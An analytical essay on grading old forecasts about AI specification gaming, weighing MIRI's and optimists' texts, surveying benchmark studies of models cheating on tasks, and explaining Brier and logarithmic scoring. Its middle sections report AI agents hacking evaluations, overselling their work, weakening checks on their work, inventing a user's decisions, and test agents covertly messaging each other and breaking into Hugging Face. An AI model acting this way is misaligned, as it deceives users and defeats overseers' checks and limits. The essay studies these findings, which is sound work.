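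Soares later answered Barnett's request by proposing to train a model only on text from 1990 or earlier and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. This is a proper forecast, but Soares warned that it only tangentially tested the ability they were discussing, so it would be a mistake to grade his views on specification by it.

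### The note on the 2007 essay

In his May 2024 note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and MIRI had predicted AI would fail to understand human values. He wrote that the essay was about the "algorithmic complexity" of those values, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that could describe them.

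The original essay supports Yudkowsky on complexity. It says that the "message length" needed to describe all the judgements you would make is finite but not small. He also points out that the central example involves an Outcome Pump and not an AI, which is true but helps his case less. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky used the same example in a 2011 paper and said explicitly there that the issue was an agent's "utility function". So by 2011 at least, he meant the story to teach readers something about AI.

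Barnett couldn't tell whether the note was aimed at him. A commenter pointed out that if it was, Barnett had already disclaimed the error several times in his post. The commenter specified that this was true of the current version, which Barnett had edited. But Barnett quoted two of the disclaimers in his first reply to Yudkowsky, so at least those two were there early on.

Other edits to Barnett's post do affect what he can claim. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he quotes his definition of value identification as specifying a function that reflects human values "with high fidelity". The current version of the post adds that the function "can be optimized safely". These standards differ because a function could match ordinary people's judgments of ordinary outcomes and still give a top score to a monstrous outcome no one had thought to ask about. GPT-4 did well by the first standard, but Soares's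 objection was about the second. A grader should therefore give Barnett's argument two entries as well.

### How to grade several readings

The dispute suggests a procedure that a grader can use on any vague passage.

1. Write down every reading that the original text supports.
2. For each one, ask what an informed reader at the time would have bet.
3. Check what else the author wrote in the same period.
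4. Grade each reading separately, and publish all the grades.

The second step keeps the grader from using hindsight. Comments that readers left under the original text are probably the best evidence for this step. People's memories, including the author's, are less reliable. One reviewer of Barnett's post argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 would have a better idea of what they contained than someone who had last read them in 2008.

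Surveys help a little. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports how researchers judged a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced system gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. So the argument was familiar well beyond MIRI in a form that sounds like a specification problem. But the survey came out after GPT-4, and people who agreed with the summary may have had quite different systems in mind.

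Soares called the scene with Mickey Mouse and the cauldron "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. His claim can be read in at least four ways.

| Reading | Evidence from the period | What GPT-4 shows |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI will not understand what Mickey wants | Soares's 2016 paper and Yudkowsky's 2016 talk both assume that it could | It would be false, but MIRI did not forecast it |
| A general AI will take everyday requests too literally and do serious damage | The task is an everyday one, and Soares blames what Mickey left out | It counts against this reading |
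| A system that maximises a formula written by a programmer will do damage, because the formula will leave something out | Mickey's instructions appear in the talk as a program with an objective | Very little, because nobody built GPT-4 this way |
| A smarter-than-human system that pursues a simple goal as hard as it can will go to extremes | Soares says his subject is smarter-than-human AI | Very little, because GPT-4 was not such a system |

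To apply the second step, imagine that somebody had offered Soares's audience a bet in 2017 that, within ten years, a general-purpose AI that anyone can talk to would be asked to fill a cauldron and would suggest filling it to a sensible level and then stopping. Listeners who took the talk in the second sense should have bet against this, while those who took it in the fourth sense could have accepted that a weaker system would manage it. I suspect many listeners would have had to ask which kind of AI the bet meant, because the talk was about machines smarter than people, and few expected a fluent chatbot to come first.

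Participants in the 2023 dispute remembered the example differently. One recalled that MIRI had really meant mundane tasks, and that MIRI had said "over and over again" that nobody knew how to direct a general AI to do them safely. Bensinger said the point was that even a small task is hard to turn into a ranking of outcomes that a system can maximise without serious harm. His explanation fits Arbital's version of the story, in which the system keeps adding water to make it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. It also fits Yudkowsky's remark on the same site that most possible utility functions "do not care" what we meant unless someone builds them to.

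It is fairest to grade each reading separately. MIRI gets no penalty for the first. GPT-4 counted against the second, and anyone who had learned from the talk to expect a chatbot to take instructions literally should have changed their mind. The third depends on a way of building AI that chatbot developers didn't use, and GPT-4 doesn't settle the fourth. A grader who needs a single score should choose the reading before looking at the outcomes and explain the choice. Averaging the four would let an author improve a bad score by being vaguer.

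### "Isn't a big problem"

Optimists' phrases need the same treatment, including the remark, probably by Turner, that edge instantiation "isn't a big problem". From the strictest reading to the most charitable, this could mean that edge instantiation never happens, that it happens too rarely for ordinary users to notice, that developers can fix it without much trouble, or that it happens regularly but doesn't stop the product being useful.

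Suppose a coding assistant finds an extreme and unwanted solution to one task in 50, and a programmer gives it 50 tasks a week. The programmer will then see the problem about once a week, so "never happens" and "users won't notice" are both false. But the assistant may still save the programmer hours of work, in which case the charitable reading, that it is useful despite the problem, is true. The example doesn't show whether developers can fix the problem easily, because that depends on the results of their attempts.

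An informed reader in late 2023 would have been confident that "never happens" was false, since researchers had been collecting examples of specification gaming for years. The reader would have been just as confident that "does not stop the product being useful" was true, because people were already using GPT-4 for work, so a forecaster deserves little credit for predicting it. The readings in between were much less certain, so they are the ones worth grading.

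Turner's other writing suggests that by "isn't a big problem" he could also have meant that the mechanism behind edge instantiation is mostly absent from language models. In 2022 he had argued that reward in training shapes how a system thinks, and that the trained system won't necessarily treat reward as its goal. If that is right, a flawed reward model needn't produce a system that searches for the most extreme way to score well. This reading fits the rest of his comment, where he says the reward model doesn't have to be perfect.

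Turner has since written that specification gaming happens often in leading models, and that his 2022 argument was about systems that value the reward signal itself, which is a different problem. As evidence from the period, he notes that another researcher objected that one of his training plans didn't explain why the AI wouldn't game its specification. He didn't cite the 2022 argument in reply, although he cited it constantly elsewhere. This is only weak evidence, but a grader should accept the distinction because the earlier texts support it, as they do Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference. Neither distinction settles what its author meant by his vaguer remarks.

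### Where the texts run out

Some of the dispute over MIRI can't be settled by reading more carefully. The Arbital page on value identification is only three sentences long, and Bensinger himself wasn't sure whether "pinpointing" valuable outcomes meant getting them into an AI's beliefs or into its goals.

"Human values" is ambiguous too. One participant pointed out that Barnett used it to mean what people say when asked, while MIRI often meant what people would conclude after very long reflection. GPT-4 is good at the first but provides little evidence about the second. Both sides can find support in the old texts. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that no training data could fully mark out a category such as "good", since people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases. But Barnett found an Arbital page on AIs built for limited tasks. These AIs need only a much simpler description of what people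 want, yet the page lowers the difficulty only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

It is also unclear how much of the alignment problem MIRI thought specification accounted for. Barnett, in what he called a caricature of MIRI's position, put it at 1 per cent. Soares put "picking something worth optimizing for" at less than 20 per cent, but he did so in the 2023 discussion, and none of the older passages that the two sides quoted contains a figure. Progress on specification should change MIRI's overall view more if the right figure is nearer 20 per cent.

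We can't learn from the old texts whether GPT-4 cared about anything. One participant asked how anyone could know that it only predicted human preferences and had none of its own, and what evidence would make that claim more likely to be true than false. Nobody gave a test that everyone agreed on. Until there is one, a grader can record the claim that an AI would not care about human values, but can't use GPT-4's good behaviour to mark it right or wrong.

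## Choosing the evidence that counts as an outcome

After writing down what "AI will find loopholes" could have meant, a grader can't simply look up how often AI systems find them, because the rate varies enormously with how it is measured, even for a single model. One example is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and that many people have since tested.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and o3 cheated on 49 per cent of one set. On the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, o3's cheating rate was 11.8 per cent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested o3 on games with planted loopholes.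 o3 exploited one kind of loophole in 35 per cent of trials and never exploited two other kinds.

All of these figures can be correct, so anyone who wants o3 to look honest or dishonest can accurately quote one that supports their view. Its ranking against other models also varies between studies. It cheated by far the most of the five models compared in *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, but six of the other 11 models in Roth and colleagues' games had higher average rates.

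A grader would probably also consult other studies, which differ in what they examine. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write whole programs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), by the research group Transluce, examines sessions in which programmers used agents for real work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the most capable agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved in the institute's cybersecurity tests.

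| Study | Who and what | How the study identified cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2025 | o3 on AI research tasks | People and AI judges examined the runs | About 30% of runs |
| Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | Eight models on impossible programming tasks | Any pass counted | GPT-5: 2.9% on one set, 76% on another |
| METR, February–March 2026 | Leading companies' agents on tasks that take people over eight hours | METR looked for hacked evaluations and other cheating | At least 16% of apparent successes |
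| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, May 2026 | 13 models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts available | Fixed rules applied to a log of each run | 0% to 13.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, May 2026 | Coding agents on 30 programs of very different sizes | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Gaps of up to 100 points on the largest programs |
| Roth and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 models on 21 games with planted loopholes | Automatic flags on each loophole | Averages of 8.5% to 28.5% |
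| Transluce, August 2026 | Agents in 8,600 real coding sessions | An AI judge with written criteria | Severe cases of two behaviours: 1.8% and 1.9% |
| Britain's AI safety institute, reported by The Decoder | Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks | The institute looked for shortcuts, workarounds and forbidden actions | All five tried to cheat; GPT-5.4: 14.1% |

### What the model was told

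METR also tried adding different instructions to a task, and Rogero reprints the results.

| Instruction | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| The original task, with nothing added | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

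The important result is that none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating. The differences between the rows are weak evidence. Every figure is a multiple of five, so METR may have made as few as 20 attempts with each instruction. If so, the surprising rise to 95 per cent amounts to three more attempts with cheating.

Zhong and colleagues found nearly the opposite with GPT-5. On a set of short programming puzzles, it cheated in up to 92 per cent of tasks under loose instructions, although these forbade modifying the tests. The rate fell to 1 per cent when stricter instructions told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

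The two results may be compatible, because METR's requests mostly told the model what to avoid, while the stricter instructions also gave it something acceptable to do when it got stuck. In another of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, models could end a task by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. These rates come from tasks based on real software projects, where strict wording was less effective, lowering GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

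Roth and colleagues tried rules and threats on five models. An explicit ban lowered every model's rate of hacking but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under this threat.

A forecast that AI will "do what we ask" therefore needs to specify how people ask. The 1 per cent and 92 per cent figures come from the same model on the same puzzles, and a careful programmer and a hurried one could each have seen results that match their opinion.

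### What counts as cheating

In most tests, somebody has to judge whether an action was a trick or a clever solution. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by altering a test so that it contradicts the written description of the task. They told the models to follow the description. A program that does so must fail the test, so a model whose program passes must have cheated.

This gives an unusually clean measurement, but few of the tasks people give AI are impossible, and a model that is honest whenever honesty can succeed might still score very badly. The method also counts only cheats that work, so a model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as an honest one.

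In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by contrast, Thaman used tasks with an honest solution, such as cleaning up data or finding the cause of a fault in a long log. The shortcuts were ones that careless test designers leave behind, such as files containing answers. Software recorded each model's actions and used fixed rules to flag cheating. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, he disagreed with three of the flags and found no missed cases. Two Claude models scored zero, but with this number of trials, that is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 per cent, and both models occasionally cheated on harder versions of the tasks.

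SpecBench instead measures how much better an agent's program does on visible tests than on hidden ones. The agent receives a description of the program and a set of tests that each check one feature. Zhao and colleagues then run hidden tests that use the features together, as users will according to the description. If a program passes 100 per cent of the visible tests and 35 per cent of the hidden ones, its "reward hacking gap" is 65 points.

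One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Instead, it stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, scoring 97 per cent on those tests and zero on the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run produced a genuine compiler, but it scored only 53 per cent on the visible tests. The agent worked inside a separate search program that kept whichever attempt scored highest, so the model wasn't solely responsible for the final choice.

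Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose parts worked individually but not together, which a well-meaning programmer in a hurry might also write. A program like this passes the visible tests without doing what the user wanted, so it arguably meets the definition of specification gaming. But a forecaster who predicted that AI would look for loopholes shouldn't get credit for ordinary bugs. Before using SpecBench, a grader should decide whether unintended failures count.

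The planted loopholes in the games have a similar problem. The instructions didn't forbid models from reading the other files on the computer, so a model that opened the solution file out of curiosity would have triggered a flag. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that most of the hacks were deliberate, because models that hacked once nearly always did it again and some discussed the cheating in their written reasoning. The models' written reasoning is fairly persuasive evidence, but the repetition is weaker, since a model that believed it was allowed to read the file would keep reading it.

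Transluce's study covers more than gaming a test. It includes "overselling", in which an agent gives the user a falsely favourable account of its work, and "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. In one case an agent tried to interview a user about a project, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned blank answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them for other agents to follow.

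Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and whenever it considered something severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued the opposite case. A severe rating required either flagrant misconduct or serious consequences, such as releasing unreviewed code to the public. The researchers took particular care to avoid false alarms in this category and told the judge to treat unknowns as not severe. They also found lies of omission hard to catch, so the true rate of severe cases may be higher than 2 per cent.

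### A percentage of what?

METR's figure of at least 16 per cent applies to runs that had apparently succeeded. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, seem to complete 50, and cheated on eight of those 50. The cheating rate is 16 per cent of apparent successes but 8 per cent of attempts. Someone who receives finished work will care more about the first figure, because failed attempts are easier to recognise and throw away.

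Some of the most alarming statistics have denominators of this kind. Rogero cites a June 2026 report by the coding-tool maker Cursor on 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. An AI auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs the model had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out, so the figure isn't the share of all runs in which the model cheated. Rogero also quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, in which agents recreate a program without seeing its code. That finding comes from METR's report on the same two months that the 16 per cent figure covers.

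In Roth and colleagues' comparison, a trial consists of three games in a row, and the trial counts as a hack if the model exploits a loophole in any of them. A model that cheated in exactly one game per trial would have a hack rate of 100 per cent, even though it played two-thirds of its games honestly.

Whether failed attempts count as outcomes depends on the forecast. On a test of web research called BrowseComp, Anthropic documented two occasions when Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the answer key and 16 when it tried and failed. The count is 18 if the forecast was about what models will try to do, and two if it was about what they will achieve. Headlines tend to emphasise attempts. The Decoder's headline is accurate, but GPT-5.4's rate in the British tests was 14.1 per cent.

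Averages over real users can also be hard to interpret. A single user accounted for almost half of Transluce's severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because they had set unusually explicit rules for reviewing code. Many other sessions had no review to evade. To measure what agents do when someone is checking their work, we would exclude those sessions, which would raise the rate.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

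Pessimists expected more capable systems to find more loopholes, so the trend with capability matters more to the dispute than any single rate. In a September 2026 review for MIRI, Rogero calls the results "mixed". MIRI's researchers developed many of the pessimists' arguments, so the review's choice of examples deserves some caution. But a finding of mixed results is more believable from an organisation whose arguments a clear upward trend would have supported.

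Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, which cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. (One of the three authors, Nicholas Carlini, works at Anthropic.) Cursor also found that more capable models cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 also support the trend. The model cheated on software tasks more often than any public model tested with the same setup, so often that METR didn't regard the results as a reliable measure of its ability.

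Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. Their stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results, although none eliminated the gap. Roth and colleagues' games show no obvious trend. Gemma 4 had the lowest rate of wins without hacking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, but their average hack rates were almost the same, at 9.0 and 9.5 per cent.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* doesn't settle the matter either. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks and never cheated on the standard versions, while o3 completed nearly as many and had the second-highest cheating rate. Across all 13 models, the correlation between completion rate and cheating rate works out to about 0.26, which is weak for so few models.

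Comparisons between models from the same company also give mixed evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 completed slightly more of Thaman's standard tasks than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never cheated, while the older model cheated in 3.9 per cent of cases. An optimist could reasonably infer from this that a developer can improve ability and honesty together, at least in tests like these. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Flash and also cheated more, in 4.6 per cent of cases against 0.8.

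Part of the conflict comes from the measurements. A weak programmer who tries hard may pass simple tests and fail complicated ones, so SpecBench would show smaller gaps for stronger models even if no model ever tried to cheat. ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheats, and stronger models are presumably better at cheating successfully, so it would tend to show higher cheating rates for them even if all models tried to cheat equally often.

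A model's cheating rate also depends on how hard its tasks are. A model that cheats on half of the tasks it can't do honestly will cheat on 20 out of 100 if 40 are beyond it. On the same tasks, a stronger model with the same habit might find only 10 too hard and cheat on 5. But people will give the stronger model harder work, and if 60 out of 100 of those tasks are beyond it, it will cheat on 30, more than the weaker model did.

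The evidence on difficulty is much more consistent than the evidence on capability. All 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, with rates on the harder versions from 1.2 to 22.3 per cent. Most of Roth and colleagues' models cheated more as the games got harder. In SpecBench, the worst gaps grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

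Training is another possible explanation. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. V3, which learned mainly from examples of good answers, cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 per cent. R1-Zero completed only slightly more tasks, so capability can hardly explain the difference. This is only one pair, and their training differed in other ways too. Still, when a grader ranks models by capability, a trend in cheating that seems to come from capability may really come from how the models were trained.

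### The Hugging Face break-in

Some evidence comes as individual incidents rather than rates. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had already spent more than two months misusing one of the company's internal systems, at first to pass messages to one another. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. The attacks on Hugging Face and several other victims soon followed.

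Rogero describes the agents as apparently trying to cheat on their tests. If they were, the incident should count under most readings of "AI will game its specifications." If a reading requires the agent to have obtained an undeserved score, we need further evidence that it did.

The incident is also difficult to count, because it could be one event, one per victim or one per agent that took part. Even the share of agents that joined in wouldn't be a cheating rate in the usual sense, because the agents were coordinating and some may have joined only because others had. That share wouldn't tell us how likely each agent was to cheat independently.

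The break-in falls between a test and ordinary use. The agents were taking a test, but Hugging Face is a real company that hadn't agreed to take part. The harm to an outsider is what counts if the forecast was about whether such things can happen outside a laboratory. The incident is weak evidence if the forecast was about how assistants behave in everyday work.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that people discovered most known cases of reward hacking after the fact, in advanced systems that are impractical to study under controlled conditions. We usually know very little about the uneventful runs around such a case. An incident can prove that a behavior is possible and show how bad it was, but estimating how often it happens requires other evidence.

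### Which choices favour which camp

Counting how often models cheat in everyday use usually favours the optimists. In Transluce's study, severe cases of each behaviour occurred in only about one session in 50. Weighing severity favours the pessimists, because a break-in at another company matters more than many misleading progress reports.

In benchmarks the positions can be reversed. GPT-5's 76 per cent cheating rate sounds dreadful, but the cheating took place in a test environment and hurt nobody, so the optimist will want to talk about severity. METR rates incidents by how far an agent went beyond its limits and how much it tried to deceive people, which is more informative than a single count. Its overall findings partly support each side. It found that deceptive or overreaching behaviour was routine on hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no case in which an agent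 had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

A result can change completely depending on whether scorers use the best model, the worst model or an average. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the best models never cheated on the standard tasks, while the worst did so in 13.9 per cent of cases. Optimists will want to use the best model and pessimists the worst. An average reflects what people experience only if they use all the models equally. Where possible, scorers should choose based on the forecast's wording. If someone predicted that developers would be able to solve the problem, one well-behaved model that remains useful is good evidence. A prediction that users wouldn't encounter the problem has to hold for all the models that many people use.

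Typical tasks favour the optimists because they often contain no loophole worth exploiting. Tests generally favour the pessimists, as do tasks that researchers built to tempt a model. METR put little weight on such benchmarks and on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, and relied instead on incidents and its own evaluations. That seems right for estimating present danger, but a pessimist who forecast what a model would do under strong temptation should have that forecast tested under those conditions.

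The grader also has to decide whether to count repairs to the test. Thaman reduced the average cheating rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent by restricting access to files and checking the work more strictly, with almost no loss of honest performance. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell nearly to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. An optimist who predicted that good engineering would control the problem can cite these results as support. A pessimist can answer that the models had lost one opportunity to cheat and might cheat again when they found another. The grader should record the rates before and after a repair, because the first is evidence of whether models cheat when they have the opportunity, and the change between them is evidence of whether engineering can prevent it.

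Some models suspect that they are taking a test. This might make them behave better than usual, which would make optimistic forecasts look more accurate than they are. Pessimistic forecasts could get the same undeserved boost if a model cheats because it treats the test as a puzzle in which any trick is acceptable. Transluce largely avoided the problem by using real sessions.

It is better to keep runs in which a model mentions a test in its reasoning, and to report two rates, one for runs that contain signs of suspicion and one for the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 recovered answers to BrowseComp, it began by working out which benchmark it was taking. Recognising the test was part of the cheating, so discarding those runs would remove what the grader wanted to measure. If a model suspects a test but doesn't write that down, its run will still be counted with the rest.

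### A rule to write before grading

Before comparing a forecast with any results, the grader should publish a statement that covers:

- the models, and whether the best, the worst or the average of them counts
- the tasks, including their difficulty and the instructions that came with them
- the actions that count as cheating, and whether failed attempts are included
- the denominator and the minimum severity
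- the treatment of runs in which a model suspects a test.

The forecast's wording should settle as many of these choices as possible. Where it leaves two reasonable options, the grader should use both and publish both verdicts. The choice matters only if the verdicts differ, in which case the grader should say that the forecast was too vague to have a single result on that point.

For example, the statement for an optimistic forecast about everyday coding might read: "The share of real sessions in 2026, for the five most widely used coding agents combined, in which the agent weakened a check on its work without permission and caused serious consequences, including sessions where it suspected it was being tested." Anyone grading in December 2026 will already have seen some of the rates, so somebody from each camp should approve the statement before grading begins. After that, nobody may add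 or drop a study because of its result.

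## Turning words into probabilities and computing a score

Graders need a probability and an outcome to score a forecast. None of the forecasts in the record includes a numerical probability, and graders may disagree about what happened, so they have to estimate both. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a forecast that has neither problem, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow.

### Two scoring rules

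The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The 70 per cent forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. As with the Brier score, lower is better. The forecast of rain scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. Someone who gives 99 per cent to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of 4.6. At 100 per cent the logarithmic score is infinite, which no later success can offset.

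Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose you believe *q* but report *p*. Your expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what you report, and the squared term is zero only if you report *q*. If you believe 70 per cent and say 90, your expected score is worse by 0.04. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest at p = q.

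Scoring forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome lacks this property. Someone who believed 70 per cent would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Nobody was scoring the writers in the record, so they had no such reason to exaggerate, but a grader who used this rule would still rank overconfident writers above those who were honest about their doubts.

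The Brier score is safer when the probabilities come from words. Nobody can tell whether "will" meant 99 per cent or 99.9 per cent, but if the forecast fails, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 in the first case and 6.9 in the second, while the Brier score barely changes. The logarithmic score is more useful for comparing two theories by how probable each made the evidence.

### Scoring rules with loopholes

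Forecasting platforms have had specification problems too. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each person's Brier score over the time a question was open. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that this rule was improper.

In their example, an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening within two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". After two weeks you will know the answer and can safely say 0 per cent. If the event happens, the question closes early and your first forecast makes up your whole score. If it doesn't, 50 weeks of perfect forecasts dilute your early mistake. Your expected score is

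0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest when *p* is about 0.74, so someone who believes 10 per cent should report 74 per cent. Dividing by the full planned length of the question, even if it closes early, fixes the flaw. The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue during an earlier US government forecasting programme, but other participants voted not to correct it.

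Forecasters can also improve an average Brier score by choosing easy questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20 and 80 per cent, even if they know that probability exactly.

This is a serious problem for old forecasts, because the forecasters chose their own questions. A pessimist who predicted ten times that some AI system would find a loophole would easily outscore an optimist who tried to predict how often systems would do so. It is fairer to compare two forecasters only on questions that both addressed.

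### From words to numbers

In March 1951, Sherman Kent and other American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

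Kent and a colleague responded by drawing up a scale.

| Phrase | Probability | Some phrases Kent treated as equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | highly likely, virtually certain |
| Probable | 63–87% | likely, we believe, we estimate |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | chances a little better (or less) than even |
| Probably not | 20–40% | unlikely, improbable, we doubt |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | – |

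Kent thought "we expect" was becoming a synonym for "probable", which would put Barnett's expectation that multimodal models would be "fairly well aligned" at 63 to 87 per cent. Kent refused to attach odds to "possible" and its synonyms, which include "perhaps", so Barnett's forecast that the training method would scale "perhaps all the way to human level" has no assigned probability on Kent's scale.

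The scale describes how Kent wanted analysts to write, and readers may understand the words differently. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people put numbers on 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" came out at 0.79 and "quite unlikely" at 0.11, so a grader can't find the number for a negative phrase by subtracting the positive phrase's number from 1. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pooled several studies and arrived at about 0.66 for "likely", 0.68 for "probable" and 0.85 for "very likely".

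People's interpretations vary widely around these averages. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent. It also cites an experiment in which people gave the same phrase a higher number when it described a more common event. Readers may therefore assign "likely" a higher probability when it describes a chatbot making a mistake than when it describes an AI causing a catastrophe.

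Publishing an official scale only partly solves the problem. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested 924 people, whose unaided readings matched the official US scale 32 per cent of the time. Printing the numbers in brackets beside the words raised this to 66 per cent, but that doesn't help with forecasts already published without numbers, such as an essay from 2007.

The best evidence for what a word meant is a number the same author gave for it in the same period. If there isn't one, a grader can use data on how people interpret the word. *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) contains interpretations of 19 phrases from more than 5,000 people. Kucharski writes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that the largest open dataset he had previously found covered just over a hundred people. Whatever the source, the grader should write down a probability range for the word before looking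 at the outcome, then use that range for everyone who chose the word.

"A big problem" needs different treatment because "big" describes severity, which no scale of probability words covers. To turn the remark that edge instantiation "isn't a big problem" into a forecast, a grader must first choose a threshold, such as unwanted extreme solutions in more than 5 per cent of ordinary coding tasks. The grader then estimates how confident the author was that the rate would stay below that threshold. "Isn't" is a flat assertion, but people who speak flatly rarely mean 100 per cent, so Kent's range for "almost certain" seems reasonable. The grader should also try other thresholds, say 1 and 20 per cent, and publish all three results.

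### What a range does to the score

A reasonable reading of "likely" is 0.55 to 0.85. This range extends somewhat lower than Kent's because the averages in later experiments were below his 75 per cent.

| Reading of "likely" | Brier score if the event happened | Brier score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |

Every reading of the forecast scores better than a coin flip's 0.25 if the event happened and worse if it didn't. The grader therefore knows whether the forecast did better or worse than a coin flip, but only roughly by how much. If the event happened, the worst score in the range is nine times the best.

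The range also prevents the grader from favoring a forecaster by assigning different probabilities to the same word. Suppose someone called two events likely and only one happened. Reading both forecasts as 0.55 gives an average score of 0.2525, and reading both as 0.85 gives 0.3725. Both are worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. But if the grader reads the successful forecast as 0.85 and the failed one as 0.55, the average falls to 0.1625, which looks like skill. A sympathetic grader could easily do this without noticing.

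### When nobody is sure what happened

Graders may also be unsure whether the event happened. Let *r* be the probability they give to its having happened. The forecaster's score is (1 − p)² with probability *r* and p² with probability 1 − r, so the expected score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²

If the graders are 60 per cent sure that the event happened and the forecast was 70 per cent, this comes to

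0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.054 + 0.196 = 0.25

The forecast scores the same as a coin flip, even though the graders lean towards thinking the forecaster was right, because a miss at 70 per cent worsens the score much more than a hit improves it.

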